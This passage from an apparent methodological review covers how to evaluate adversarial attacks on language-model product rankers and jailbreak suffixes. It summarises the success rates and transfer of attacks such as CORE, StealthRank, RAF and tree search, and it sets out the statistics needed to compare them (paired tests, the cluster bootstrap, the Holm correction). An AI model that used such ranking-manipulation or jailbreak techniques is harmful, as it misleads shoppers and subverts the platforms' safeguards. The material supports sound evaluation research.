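The last column looks like overfitting to the rankers used in the search. On GPT-5, only four of the 15 optimised prompts scored above zero. The best scored +0.11, with a standard error of 0.07. If none of the 15 had any effect and their errors were independent, the best would be expected to score about +0.12 by chance.

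The change in score from the starting prompt is a better guide to overfitting than the final score on a held-out model, which may be low because the prompts started lower on that model or because the model is harder to influence. The change averaged 0.80 places on the two held-out rankers and 0.75 on the three used in the search, so there is no sign of overfitting to those three. Each ranker's original ranking, including any luck in it, also cancels out of the change.

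Two held-out models are a small sample, though, and the optimiser was told to help the worst ranker, which complicates the comparison. The prompts did best on Llama from the start, so that instruction gave little weight to raising Llama's score further. A search aimed at Llama alone might have gained more there, which would have widened the gap between used and held-out rankers.

GPT-5 isn't always hard to influence either. When GPT-5 rewrote the descriptions from a one-sentence prompt, the products rose by 0.41 places on the GPT-5 ranker. When GPT-4.1 used the same prompt, they fell by 0.07. The researchers also ran a separate search for rewrites that rank well without looking manipulative, again excluding GPT-5 and Claude. Its four final prompts raised products by an average of 0.58 places on GPT-5 and between 0.07 and 0.38 on the other four rankers. That test had only 200 pairs, but the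 result is hard to reconcile with the idea that GPT-5 resists every rewrite.

### How much the search added

The worst starting prompts improved the most. One asked for a short story instead of a description, and the researchers included it because they expected it to do badly. It lowered products by more than four places, so almost any sensible revision would have helped. That prompt and three other poor ones (advertising copy, foreign expressions and a single plain sentence) account for about three quarters of the total improvement. The other 11 prompts improved by an average of 0.25 places, and they still improved more on GPT-5 and Claude than on the three rankers used in the search.

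A tougher comparison is with the one-sentence prompt, which asks for a description that a language model would rank higher. With GPT-4.1 as the writer, it averaged −0.03 places over the five rankers, and the 15 optimised prompts averaged +0.02. The typical search therefore produced a prompt that did about as well as the one-sentence prompt.

Five optimised prompts beat the best hand-written one, which averaged +0.14, and the best of the five averaged +0.29. But picking them by their test scores brings back the winner's curse. Changing the writer made a bigger difference than optimising the prompt. With the one-sentence prompt, GPT-5 averaged +0.56 and Claude averaged +0.57.

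E-GEO used the same ranking instructions in the search and the test, so its results don't show what would happen if a shop changed them. These instructions tell the ranker to penalize misleading or manipulative descriptions. A strategy that does well under them might not be the best one for a shop whose instructions leave this out.

### Reruns of the ranker

The researchers also repeated the rankings on 200 queries for eight combinations of writer and ranker, keeping the rewritten descriptions the same but changing the ranker's seed or temperature. The average score for a combination moved by up to 0.17 places. This is more than the gaps between many of the hand-written prompts, seven of which scored between −0.21 and −0.10 on GPT-5.

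However, those seven scores come from 2,000 queries, ten times as many as the reruns, so they should be less noisy. Within a combination, the rerun averages had a standard deviation of about 0.06 places, which would fall to about 0.02 with 2,000 queries. The standard errors in the main test are 0.05 to 0.09 and already include this noise, so the ranker's randomness is only a small part of the uncertainty.

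The reruns did not include the search, and the researchers did not repeat it from the same starting prompt. The 15 optimised prompts had averages over the five rankers from −0.42 to +0.29, a much wider range than the reruns produced. Some of that spread comes from the different starting prompts and some from luck in the search. Running several searches from one starting prompt would show how much comes from luck.

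### Transfer from one prompt to another

Jailbreak researchers have tested transfer across prompts more directly, by adding a text optimised for one harmful request to other requests. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) did this with four open models in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. For each model, they ran 100 searches with different seeds on each of 100 requests, then tried every resulting text on the other 99.

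Some texts failed on their own request but worked on others. Some requests were vulnerable to many texts, and some texts worked on many requests. In Ball and colleagues' statistical model, similarity in meaning between the two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in success. Most of the variation it could explain came from differences between individual requests and between individual texts. The 990,000 results per language model are far from independent, since they all come from the same 100 requests.

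This suggests that holding out requests on a different topic may not make a jailbreak test much harder. It doesn't show that near-copies are harmless, because a benchmark meant to cover many kinds of harm probably contains few near-copies. It may also not apply to products, where an attack can depend on a particular competitor.

In an appendix to *AnchorRep*, a paper on a jailbreak defence, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) found little evidence that the text with the lowest loss in the search transfers best. They tested 15 texts on Mistral-7B, a weakly protected model, using 29 requests that none of the texts had been optimised for. The texts worked in 51.3% of trials overall. Those with a higher loss worked in 71.3% of trials, compared with 46.3% for those with a lower loss.

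Judging by the percentages, only three texts were in the higher-loss group, against 12 in the other. One of the three worked on 27 of the 29 requests, and the other two averaged about 60%. The texts also came from searches on five different models, so their losses may not be comparable. A text found on a well-protected model could have a high loss there but work easily on a weaker model. Ball and colleagues saw a similar pattern, in which texts from the better-protected Llama 3.2 transferred to Qwen better than texts from Qwen transferred to Llama 3.2.

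A second experiment avoids that problem by varying only the length of the search on Mistral-7B. Going from 10 steps to 500 cut the average loss from 2.94 to 1.06, but transfer to other requests rose only from 30.0% to 36.2%. The difference is five successes in 80 trials, so the true gain could be zero or as much as 20 points. Both experiments also need a baseline with no added text, since Mistral-7B may answer some of these requests anyway.

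The two experiments gave opposite results on whether a lower loss helps, and neither is large. Still, they give researchers a reason to choose texts by their success on validation requests rather than by their loss in the search. The results may also apply only to weak models, because transfer was below 1% on Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B.

### The full search pipeline

E-GEO and most other ranking tests guarantee the target product a place on the ranker's list. In a real shop, search software first retrieves a short list from the whole catalogue, and editing a description can change whether the product gets onto it. The chance that an edited product ends up among the recommendations is

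P(recommended) = P(retrieved) × P(recommended, if retrieved).

A test with a fixed list measures only the second factor. Suppose an edit raises that factor from 20% to 30% but lowers the chance of retrieval from 90% to 50%. The fixed-list test shows a clear improvement, but the product's overall chance falls from 18% to 15%.

Losses like this occur with ordinary rewrites. *SAGEO Arena* (2026) is a test environment that puts each edited web page back into the search index and follows it through retrieval, reranking and the final answer. According to the survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), rewriting the body text in this environment reduced the pages' presence by about 9% in the top 20 retrieved results, 16% in the top ten after reranking, and 6% in the final answer. The smaller loss in the final answer suggests that the rewrites helped the pages that reached that stage,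 but not enough to make up for those that dropped out.

Most published success rates for attacks on product rankings come from fixed lists. In *Controlling Output Rankings in Generative Engines for LLM-based Search*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported that their CORE attack put 80.3% of target products in first place and 91.4% in the top five. They tuned the strongest versions on the same models they tested, so these rates don't measure transfer to a new model either.

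*Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven attacks, including two versions of CORE, on both a fixed list and a full pipeline. In both tests, a ranker ordered ten products and passed the top five to a model that recommended three. The fixed-list test always used the same ten products, while the full test searched the catalogue again after the edit, so the target product could drop out. The table shows results for products that had been in tenth place, averaged over two kinds of retrieval software. TAP is Pfrommer and colleagues' tree search.

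| Attack | Still retrieved after the edit | Recommended, fixed list | Recommended, full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 88.3% | 56.8% | 40.3% |
| CORE-Review | 92.3% | 55.0% | 46.8% |
| CORE-Reason | 94.8% | 49.5% | 53.5% |
| Fixed instruction | 59.3% | 43.5% | 14.8% |
| StealthRank | 76.8% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| RAF | 76.8% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Coffee-machine attack | 71.3% | 1.3% | 0.8% |

The pipeline changed which attack looked strongest. TAP came first with the fixed list but only third in the full test, where CORE-Reason led CORE-Review by about 7 points. Retrieval losses alone would have lowered TAP's success rate only to about 50%. The rest of the drop came from the ranker, which often left the product out of the top five.

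Yin and colleagues conclude that earlier tests substantially overstated how well these attacks work. The table supports this for the fixed instruction and TAP, but not for the last three attacks. Those had already failed with the fixed list, so the pipeline can't be the reason they fail.

The result also depends on where the product started. For products that had been in sixth place, the average success rate of the seven attacks was about 33% in both tests. Tenth place is the end of the list, so even a harmless edit might push a product out. Making a neutral edit of the same length to the same products would show how often that happens. The study also used only one 8-billion-parameter model for both ranking and recommending.

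CORE-Reason did better in the full pipeline partly because its texts tend to repeat the shopper's query, which helps the retrieval software match the product to it. A seller can't normally know the query in advance. The experiment therefore tests a new pipeline but not new queries, and CORE-Reason's lead might shrink if shoppers worded their requests differently.

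## How many products and repeated runs are needed to tell two attacks apart?

Suppose a researcher tests two attacks on the same 100 products, each in its own list of competitors. Attack A puts 62 of them in first place and attack B puts 58. If A's true lead is four percentage points, the researcher would need nearly 1,000 products to detect it reliably, and several times more if many of the products came from the same lists.

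### Comparing the attacks item by item

If each attack had its own 100 products, the errors in the two scores would be independent. With success rates p_A and p_B on n products each, the standard error of the difference would be

√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n + p_B(1 − p_B)/n) = √(0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.58 × 0.42/100) = 6.9 points.

A's lead of 4 points would then have a 95% interval from about −10 to 18 points.

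Since both attacks faced the same products, a paired comparison is more precise. Suppose the results were:

| | B succeeded | B failed |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeded | 50 | 12 |
| A failed | 8 | 30 |

The attacks got the same result on 80 products, so only the other 20 can separate them. If d is the share of products on which they disagree and δ is the gap between their success rates, the standard error is

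√((d − δ²)/n) = √((0.20 − 0.0016)/100) = 4.5 points.

The interval narrows to between −5 and 13 points, which still includes zero. It also includes a ten-point lead, so the test is not evidence that the attacks are equally good.

McNemar's test asks how surprising a 12–8 split would be if the attacks were equally good, so that each disagreement was a coin flip. The chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

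p = 2 × [C(20,12) + C(20,13) + … + C(20,20)] / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.50,

where C(20,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 20 products. A would have to win 15 of the 20 to bring p below 0.05. The free software library that Chandrahas (2026) describes in *evalci* uses this exact calculation for fewer than 25 disagreements and an approximation for more.

If every possible split of the disagreements was equally plausible before the test, the probability that A is the better attack is now about 81%. That may be enough to choose which attack to develop further, but it is weak support for a published claim that A is better. The p-value of 0.50 is not the probability that the attacks are equal.

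For rank gain, the researcher subtracts B's gain from A's on each product and divides the standard deviation of these differences by √n. Chandrahas's library can also test the differences by randomly flipping their signs many times and counting how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the observed average.

Pairing helps when attacks tend to succeed on the same items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, expects such overlap even between unrelated models and says pairing adds precision without extra runs. But two attacks that exploit different weaknesses may succeed on different items, in which case pairing helps little. Pairing also requires the result for every item, which many papers don't publish.

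### How many items?

The power of a test is the chance that it detects a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Miller's formula for the number of items is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ²,

where V is the variance of the difference for a single item. For separate sets of items, V is p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B), or 0.479 in this example, which gives about 2,350 items per attack. For shared items V is d − δ², or 0.198, which gives about 970 items in total.

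The researcher has to estimate d, the share of items on which the two attacks disagree, before the test. If d is only 10%, about 480 items are enough. Wang found that the paired variance for two language models is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is one model's accuracy. At a success rate of 60%, that variance is 0.24, which would require about 1,180 items. Two versions of the same attack will probably disagree less often than two unrelated models.

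With 100 shared items, a test has only about a 15% chance of detecting a real four-point lead. To be significant, the measured lead would have to be about nine or ten points, more than twice its true size. This overestimate is another form of the winner's curse, and it affects small studies whenever researchers publish only significant results.

Miller also gives an example in which 969 questions are enough to detect a three-point gap, assuming that scores don't vary between runs. With one yes-or-no result per question and disagreement on 20% of questions, detecting the same gap takes about 1,740. Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions.

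Repeating each item can make up for part of a shortage of items. In another of Miller's examples, going from one reply per question to ten lowers the smallest gap that 198 questions can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Wang gives a similar example with 164 programming problems. Two models needed to differ by 11 points for a significant result with an unpaired test, and by only 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging. (These are thresholds for significance. A test would miss a true gap of exactly that size about half the time.)

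### Products from the same list

So far we have assumed that each product has its own list. In Nimase and colleagues' benchmark, 729 target products come from 83 lists, and the products in a list share a query and competitors. If an attack works on one of them, it is more likely to work on the others, so an extra product from the same list adds less information than one from a new list.

The usual correction is the design effect:

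design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of products per list and r is the correlation between results within a list. With 729/83 = 8.8 products per list and an assumed r of 0.3, the design effect is about 3.3. The 729 products are then worth about 219 independent ones, and the standard error is 1.8 times what the simple formula gives. If the attacks disagree on 20% of products, the smallest gap that such a test can reliably detect is about eight points.

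If r is 0.3, a list of any length gives less information than 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent products. Adding lists is therefore much more useful than lengthening them. To detect a four-point lead with lists of ten products, the researcher would need about 360 lists, or 3,600 products.

An r of 0.3 is plausible, but r can be much higher or lower. Miller reports that on a maths test with the same 250 questions in ten languages, clustering made the standard error 1.9 times as large, which implies an r of about 0.28. On a reading test with many questions per passage, clustering made it three times as large.

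Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found an r of 0.74 between versions of the same maths question, but typically 0.03 between programming tasks from the same project. To compare two attacks, we need the r of the differences between their results. This may be smaller than the r for either attack's scores alone, because some of what makes a list easy or hard affects both attacks.

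### The cluster bootstrap

A cluster bootstrap allows for this correlation without requiring an estimate of r. It treats the lists in the test as a stand-in for all the lists that the researcher could have drawn:

1. For each product, subtract B's result from A's.
2. Draw 83 lists at random from the 83, putting each one back after drawing it. Some lists will appear twice or more and others not at all.
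3. Keep every product in each drawn list and average all their differences.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Use the standard deviation of the averages as the standard error, and the middle 95% of them as the interval.

Nimase and colleagues do this 5,000 times, drawing lists separately within each of their five datasets. When the same attack text is used for every product, a lucky or unlucky search also affects all the results together. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) therefore redraws both the search runs and the test items each time, and keeps the items paired across conditions.

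The method works badly with few clusters. Qiu tested it on 100 maths problems made from only ten original templates. An ordinary 95% interval contained the true score 51% of the time, and the cluster bootstrap interval contained it 85% of the time. Widening the ordinary interval with an r estimated from other questions raised its coverage to about 93%. Qiu recommends estimating r from earlier results on the same benchmark, or from a pilot with at least 15 sources.

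One of Nimase and colleagues' datasets has only three lists, yet it counts for a fifth of the overall average. Resampling three lists underestimates that dataset's standard error by nearly a fifth on average.

### How many seeds?

When an attack uses the same text for every product, only repeating the search can reduce the error due to luck in the search. For k runs whose scores have a sample standard deviation of s, the 95% interval extends t × s/√k on either side of their average. The multiplier t is large when k is small because s is then a rough estimate. The table also shows this half-width for an s of 6 points, the spread between searches in the earlier variance example.

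| Seeds | Half-width | Half-width if s is 6 points | Smallest possible p in a sign-flip test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.48s | 14.9 points | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.24s | 7.4 points | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.72s | 4.3 points | 0.002 |

These half-widths are for one attack. If A and B each have independent searches with a standard deviation of 6 points, the difference between one search of each has a standard deviation of 8.5 points. With ten searches per attack, the half-width for the average difference would be about 6 points. Detecting a four-point lead with 80% power would take more than 35 searches per attack, even with unlimited products.

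The last column applies when both attacks use the same seeds and the researcher computes p by flipping the signs of the differences between the attacks' results on each seed. With five seeds, p can't fall below 2/2⁵, or about 0.06, even if A wins on all of them.

Sharing a seed between two attacks helps only if the seed controls something that affects both, such as the product order. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* used shared tool orders to test a defence that repeats the user's task after each tool result. In two earlier comparisons, each with a single seed, the defence had lowered attack success by 4.5 and 1.8 points. A follow-up test, fixed in advance, compared the agent with and without the defence under eight new tool orders. Attack success fell under all eight, by an average of 4.8 points (p = 0.016, corrected for testing two agents).

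Sharing the tool orders mattered because results from two sets of six orders differed by 1.6 points even without any defence. However, every run used the same 400 test cases, so the result is weaker evidence about new cases.

If a researcher runs the same 100 products five times and enters the results into McNemar's test as 500 pairs, the p-value will usually be too small, because repeated runs of a product aren't independent. The robotics study *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) had three pairs per test scene, so it relied mainly on a bootstrap that kept all the repeats of a scene together.

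### Intervals for small samples and zero successes

The standard interval for a success rate is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results are approximately normally distributed. If an attack fails on all 50 test items, this formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%. But an attack that works 6% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 50 times in a row, so 50 failures don't rule out a rate that high.

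Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend two alternatives for yes-or-no results. One is a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. The other is the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the measured rate, n is the number of items and z is 1.96.

| Result | Standard 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
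|---|---|---|
| 62 of 100 | 52% to 72% | 52% to 71% |
| 2 of 20 | −3% to 23% | 3% to 30% |
| 0 of 50 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7% |

The Wilson upper limit for 0 of 50 is 7% rather than 6% because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% risk of error at each end.

In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, the standard 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer items. An ordinary bootstrap also did badly. Miller recommends the standard interval for large tests, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates evenly between 0% and 100%, so many were extreme rates, for which the standard formula is least accurate. For attacks that succeed about 60% of the time on 100 items, the choice of interval makes little difference.

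The choice of interval method matters more for small tests with clusters. Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster gave reliable intervals at every sample size they tried. They simulated their data from the same model, which favours that method, but the method mostly held up when they changed the assumptions.

### What if the searches cost too much to repeat?

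Nimase and colleagues used about 300 GPU-hours on the tree search, 400 on RAF and 430 on StealthRank, and ran each white-box search with only one seed. Running all three attacks five times would take over 5,600 GPU-hours. For jailbreaks, Beyer and colleagues calculate in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that a standard GCG search runs the target model 256,000 times for each harmful request. Few academic groups would have enough compute to repeat that for hundreds of requests and several seeds.

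Some claims need fewer runs. A single success proves that a weakness exists, though *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) notes that it doesn't show how consistently the attack works. Large differences also take far less data to detect, because the number of items needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. Separate samples of about 90 items per attack are enough to distinguish a 70% success rate from 50%, and about 20 are enough to distinguish 80% from 40%.

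Nguyen and colleagues' own results include a gap of this size. On 50 requests, a rewriting attack scored 64% and an attack called DeepInception scored 32%. The gap is more than three standard errors even without pairing, so the choice of requests is unlikely to explain it. But the lead reversed when they changed how many attempts each attack got, with DeepInception scoring 66% and the rewriting attack 16%.

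When a small difference matters, researchers should direct their effort at the largest source of noise that more data can reduce. If every item needs its own search, that usually means adding new items. Suppose a researcher can run 500 searches, the success rate is 60%, and repeated attempts at the same request have a correlation of 0.62, as in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study. Searching 100 requests five times each gives a standard error of 4.1 percentage points, while searching 500 requests once each gives 2.2. Repeats make sense once the researcher runs out of suitable items.

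If one text serves every item, extra searches often help more, as in the earlier variance example. Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce run noise. It changes the system under test, and it can turn an item on which the attack succeeds 60% of the time into one on which it always succeeds, which makes the items differ more. In one of Miller's examples, this triples the variance between items.

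Repeated runs can also take less compute than one might expect. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, one run of 400 cases took 0.5 to 2.4 GPU-hours. The study added artificial three-point effects to real results to compare how often different tests detected them. A test on six runs per condition detected the effect every time, while McNemar's test on single runs detected it 29.5% of the time. The simulations all reused the same twelve runs, so they give only a rough estimate of the benefit of repeated runs.

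### A test plan

For the two attacks in the shop, a researcher could proceed in this order:

1. Define the estimand. For a seller who wants first place, it could be the share of products that rank first in a single reply, averaged over random product orders. Decide what size of lead would matter and calculate how many lists and searches it requires.
2. Split the data into search, development and test lists, with no product in more than one part. Use the development lists to estimate how often the attacks disagree, how similar results are within a list, and how much they vary between seeds. Beyer and colleagues suggest that benchmarks come with a small development set for this kind of work, but warn that researchers may start to treat its results as final.
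3. Freeze both attacks before opening the test lists, including their code, settings, search budgets and stopping rules. Write down the main comparison and the statistical test at the same time.
4. Run both attacks on the same test lists with several seeds. Use the same product orders for A, B and the unedited descriptions.
5. Average each product's results over its runs, subtract B's average from A's, and bootstrap whole lists. If one text serves many products, resample the searches as well.
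6. Report every run and publish the result for each product, so that others can make paired comparisons. Record technical failures separately from failed attacks. In four runs of the agent benchmark ASB, the server rejected all 400 requests, and the benchmark reported an attack success rate of 0%.

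## When does the order of attacks on a leaderboard mean anything?

A leaderboard compares many attacks, so a few will probably come out ahead of others by luck even if each comparison is sound. The order of two attacks means something if the gap between them is too large to come from this kind of luck and their order doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice such as the evaluation script. Nimase and colleagues report enough detail about their benchmark, *GEO-BENCH*, to check both conditions.

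### Fifteen methods under one protocol

The benchmark covers three white-box searches (the coffee-machine attack, RAF and StealthRank), two black-box methods (the tree search and a single request for persuasive text) and ten rewriting styles. For each style, a language model rewrites the product's whole description once, with no feedback from the ranker. One style adds quotations, for example, and another, Content Improvement, combines all the others.

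Every method is tested with the same ranking prompt and the same ten shuffled product orders. Each of the 729 products in the 83 lists is used as the target in turn, so no method can benefit from a convenient choice of target. Nimase and colleagues ran the searches on Llama-3.1-8B and then scored the same texts on three other language models. The table shows the normalised rank gain.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Mistral-7B | GPT-4o-mini |
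|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.187 | 0.096 |
| Content Improvement | 0.125 | 0.104 | 0.279 | 0.082 |
| Quotes | 0.105 | 0.143 | 0.177 | 0.071 |
| Citations | 0.098 | 0.144 | 0.172 | 0.070 |
| Single request | 0.053 | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.053 |
| StealthRank | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.005 | 0.034 |
| RAF | 0.026 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.013 |
| Coffee-machine attack | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.019 | −0.002 |

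The last row isn't comparable with the others, because the coffee-machine attack's software produced usable text for only one of the five datasets, which has 30 products. No method gained more than 0.063 on those products, and the tree search gained 0.050. On Llama, the fair gap between the tree search and the coffee-machine attack is about 0.04, although the table seems to show 0.17.

### 276 comparisons and the Holm correction

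Nimase and colleagues compared 24 variants in all, because they also tested some methods with a different attacker or rewriting model. That makes 24 × 23/2 = 276 pairs. If no two variants really differed, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce 276 × 0.05, or about 14, false positives on average. These would tend to cluster, since a variant with one lucky score would seem to beat several others.

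The simplest protection, the Bonferroni correction, is to require a p-value below 0.05/276 for every pair. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at 5% or less, but it misses many real differences. Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, gave a less strict method with the same guarantee. For this benchmark it works as follows:

1. Sort the 276 p-values from smallest to largest.
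2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/276, or 0.00018. If it is larger than that, stop, and no pair is significant.
3. Otherwise, count the pair as significant and compare the next p-value with 0.05/275, the one after with 0.05/274, and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. That pair and all the remaining ones are not significant.

In the benchmark 160 pairs passed, so the procedure stopped at the 161st, where the threshold was 0.05/116, or 0.00043.

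The threshold can get easier along the way without raising the chance of declaring any equal pair different above 5%. Suppose that 100 of the 276 pairs are equal. The chance that any of those 100 has a p-value of 0.05/100 or less is at most 5%, however much the tests overlap. If none of them does, the first equal pair to come up will fail, because at least 100 pairs, counting that one, remain untested and the threshold is therefore no higher than 0.05/100. The same argument works for any number of equal pairs, so the researcher doesn't need to know how many there are.

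Holm's procedure can offer a worthwhile gain in power over the Bonferroni correction. Holm gives an example with ten tests, in which four effects are absent, four are large and two are moderate. The Bonferroni correction detects both moderate effects 44% of the time, while Holm's procedure detects both 57% of the time.

The benchmark separates many of its methods. For example, Content Improvement beats StealthRank by 0.094, and five of the six strongest rewriting styles beat both StealthRank and RAF after correction. The methods in the 116 pairs that did not show a significant difference may still differ.

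### First and second place

On Llama, the tree search leads Content Improvement by 0.054, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.096. The interval excludes zero, but the lead is not significant after the Holm correction.

The interval's width implies a standard error of about 0.020. The lead is 2.75 times that, so its p-value is about 0.006. This would be good evidence for a single comparison planned in advance, but the Holm procedure had already stopped at a threshold of 0.00043. The lead would have needed to be about 0.069 for its p-value to fall below that threshold.

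Both statements can be true because they allow for different numbers of chances to be wrong. The method behind the interval misses the true gap about 5% of the time for any one pair, so it would miss about 14 times in 276. An interval that protects all 276 pairs at once must extend 3.75 standard errors either side instead of 1.96. For this lead it would run from about −0.02 to 0.13, which includes zero. (That is a Bonferroni interval. Holm notes that the step-by-step procedure can't produce narrower ones.)

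The standard for significance depends on what the researcher set out to compare. Suppose Nimase and colleagues had planned from the start to compare the tree search with each of the other 14 methods and to make no other comparisons. At least seven of those methods trail so far behind that their comparisons would pass the significance test first, leaving a threshold of at least 0.05/7, or about 0.007, for the rest. The same lead from the same data would then have been significant. But researchers have to make this plan before they see the results, because picking out the winner afterwards brings back the selection effect.

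This dependence on the list of comparisons is a weakness of the Holm correction. *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (2023) shows that adding a weakened version of one method can change which other pairs pass. According to *Deep Learning For Time Series Analysis With Application On Human Motion* (2025), someone whose new algorithm trails the best one could add enough algorithms to the comparison to make the deficit "not significant". Nine of the 24 variants in the benchmark are alternative versions of methods already on the list. There is no sign that anyone added them for this purpose. They also can't affect the order, because each method's rank gain is calculated independently of the other methods.

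Whether the lead is significant also depends on how the scores are averaged. Nimase and colleagues give each of the five datasets equal weight, including one with only three lists and one with only four, which makes the average noisier. When they weight every product equally instead, the lead is 0.066, with an interval from 0.045 to 0.086. That is more than six standard errors, enough to pass even the strictest Holm threshold.

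The tree search's first place on Llama is therefore fairly well supported, though it had an advantage there because it chose its texts by their results on that model. On GPT-4o-mini it is tied with Content Improvement, with a gap of 0.014 and an interval from −0.012 to 0.042. On Mistral, Content Improvement is well ahead.

### Scripts and weights

Even a highly significant gap can disappear when the researcher changes something unrelated to the attacks. The clearest case comes from Nimase and colleagues, who scored the same StealthRank texts with two evaluation scripts. The table gives the results for each dataset, from the largest drop to the smallest.

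| Dataset | StealthRank's script | Shared protocol | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| STSData | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Ragroll | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| LLM Rank Optimizer | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| C-SEO Bench | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.10 |
| RewriteToRank | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The average drop of 0.20 is larger than the gap between the best and worst methods on Llama. If a leaderboard copied each attack's score from its own paper, the order could therefore reflect differences between the scripts rather than between the attacks. The drop also ranges from almost nothing on one dataset to 0.40 on another, so no fixed adjustment would make the two sets of scores comparable.

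In jailbreak research, the choice of judge can also change the ranking. Nguyen and colleagues found that translating requests into languages with little training data ranked first of eight attacks (96.0% success) when any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, and last (2.7%) when a language model judged the replies.

Weighting matters most for RAF. Its rank gain was 0.18 on Ragroll, 0.02 on STSData, 0.02 on RewriteToRank, −0.03 on LLM Rank Optimizer and −0.06 on C-SEO Bench. The average of these five numbers is 0.026, but counting products equally raises it to 0.097, because Ragroll has 399 of the 729 products.

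The choice of weighting can reverse the order of two attacks, and both results can appear statistically solid. When datasets count equally, the single request for persuasive text beats RAF by 0.027, with an interval from 0.014 to 0.042. When products count equally, RAF wins by 0.024, with an interval from 0.007 to 0.041. Both weightings are valid. Weighting datasets equally gives an average over different kinds of catalogue, while weighting products equally describes a typical product from this collection. A seller whose products resemble Ragroll's would do better to look at the Ragroll results alone than at either average.

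The order can also change if the shop filters suspicious descriptions. Nimase and colleagues set a language-model judge to flag 6% of the original descriptions and counted any flagged edit as zero gain. The tree search's gain fell from 0.179 to 0.074, which put it behind Content Improvement, whose gain fell from 0.125 to 0.108. But with a different attacker model, the tree search kept a gain of 0.136 and stayed ahead.

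### Rankers and datasets

Nimase and colleagues measured the similarity of two orders with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when they are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.84 to 0.94 between the orders from different language-model rankers, but 0.39 to 0.89 between the orders from different datasets.

Even with a correlation that high, the top places can change from one ranker to another. Content Improvement is first on Mistral, second on Llama and fifth on Qwen, behind the tree search and three other rewriting styles. The correlations stay high largely because the same methods do badly on every ranker. Four of the ten rewriting styles never gained more than 0.03 on any of the four rankers.

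The two ranges also don't fairly compare how much rankers and datasets matter. All four rankers scored the same texts on the same products, so a method with lucky texts does better on every ranker, which makes the four orders more alike. Each dataset has its own products, and some of the disagreement between datasets is noise from the small ones. STSData has only three lists, and every method's gains on it are tiny, so the order there means very little.

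Noise is unlikely to explain all the differences in rank between benchmarks. RAF placed fourth of 14 methods on Ragroll but last on C-SEO Bench, which contains news articles and web pages as well as products.

Five datasets are also too few to predict a method's place on a sixth. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) shows how to build an interval for a model's rank on a new task, assuming that the tasks are a random sample from a larger population. Under that assumption, the sixth dataset is as likely as any of the other five to give a method its best or worst rank. The guaranteed chance that its rank on the sixth falls within the range of the first five is therefore only about two-thirds, and slightly less after allowing for measurement error.

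The order of attacks can also depend on the kind of ranker. Nimase and colleagues tested four language models and a cross-encoder, an older kind of ranker that scores each product separately instead of reading the whole list. The order of attacks on the cross-encoder had a correlation of only 0.17 to 0.59 with the orders on the language models. The cross-encoder favoured rewrites that put a summary at the top of the description, and it moved products down when the rewrite added quotations. The four language models are all from 2024 and small by current standards, so the order on today's leading models could also differ.

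### What the white-box scores leave open

The three white-box searches shuffled the product order but never used the shop's prompt, so their low scores are good evidence only that the attacks are weak when the attacker doesn't know the prompt. They may do far better when the attacker knows it. The coffee-machine attack worked in its original experiment, where the search and the test shared a prompt, and StealthRank's texts scored 0.25 under its own script.

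The tree search, by contrast, tried its candidates under the exact prompt used in the test. Its lead over the white-box searches therefore includes the benefit of knowing the prompt as well as any benefit of the search method. Nimase and colleagues say the direct test would be to run a white-box search on the shop's prompt. Running the tree search on a different prompt would complete the comparison.

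They also ran each white-box search with only one seed. Each product had its own search, so the cluster bootstrap captures luck that varies between products. But it misses any luck the searches shared because they started from the same seed, so the published intervals may be too narrow.

One accidental comparison gives a rough idea of how large the noise is. Nimase and colleagues ran StealthRank's search twice with the same settings except for the chat template, the markers that show a model where each message begins. The texts scored 0.051 with an outdated template and 0.031 with the correct one. The outdated template probably didn't help, so some of this gap may be chance. The gap is four times the one between StealthRank and RAF, so the order of those two shouldn't be taken seriously.

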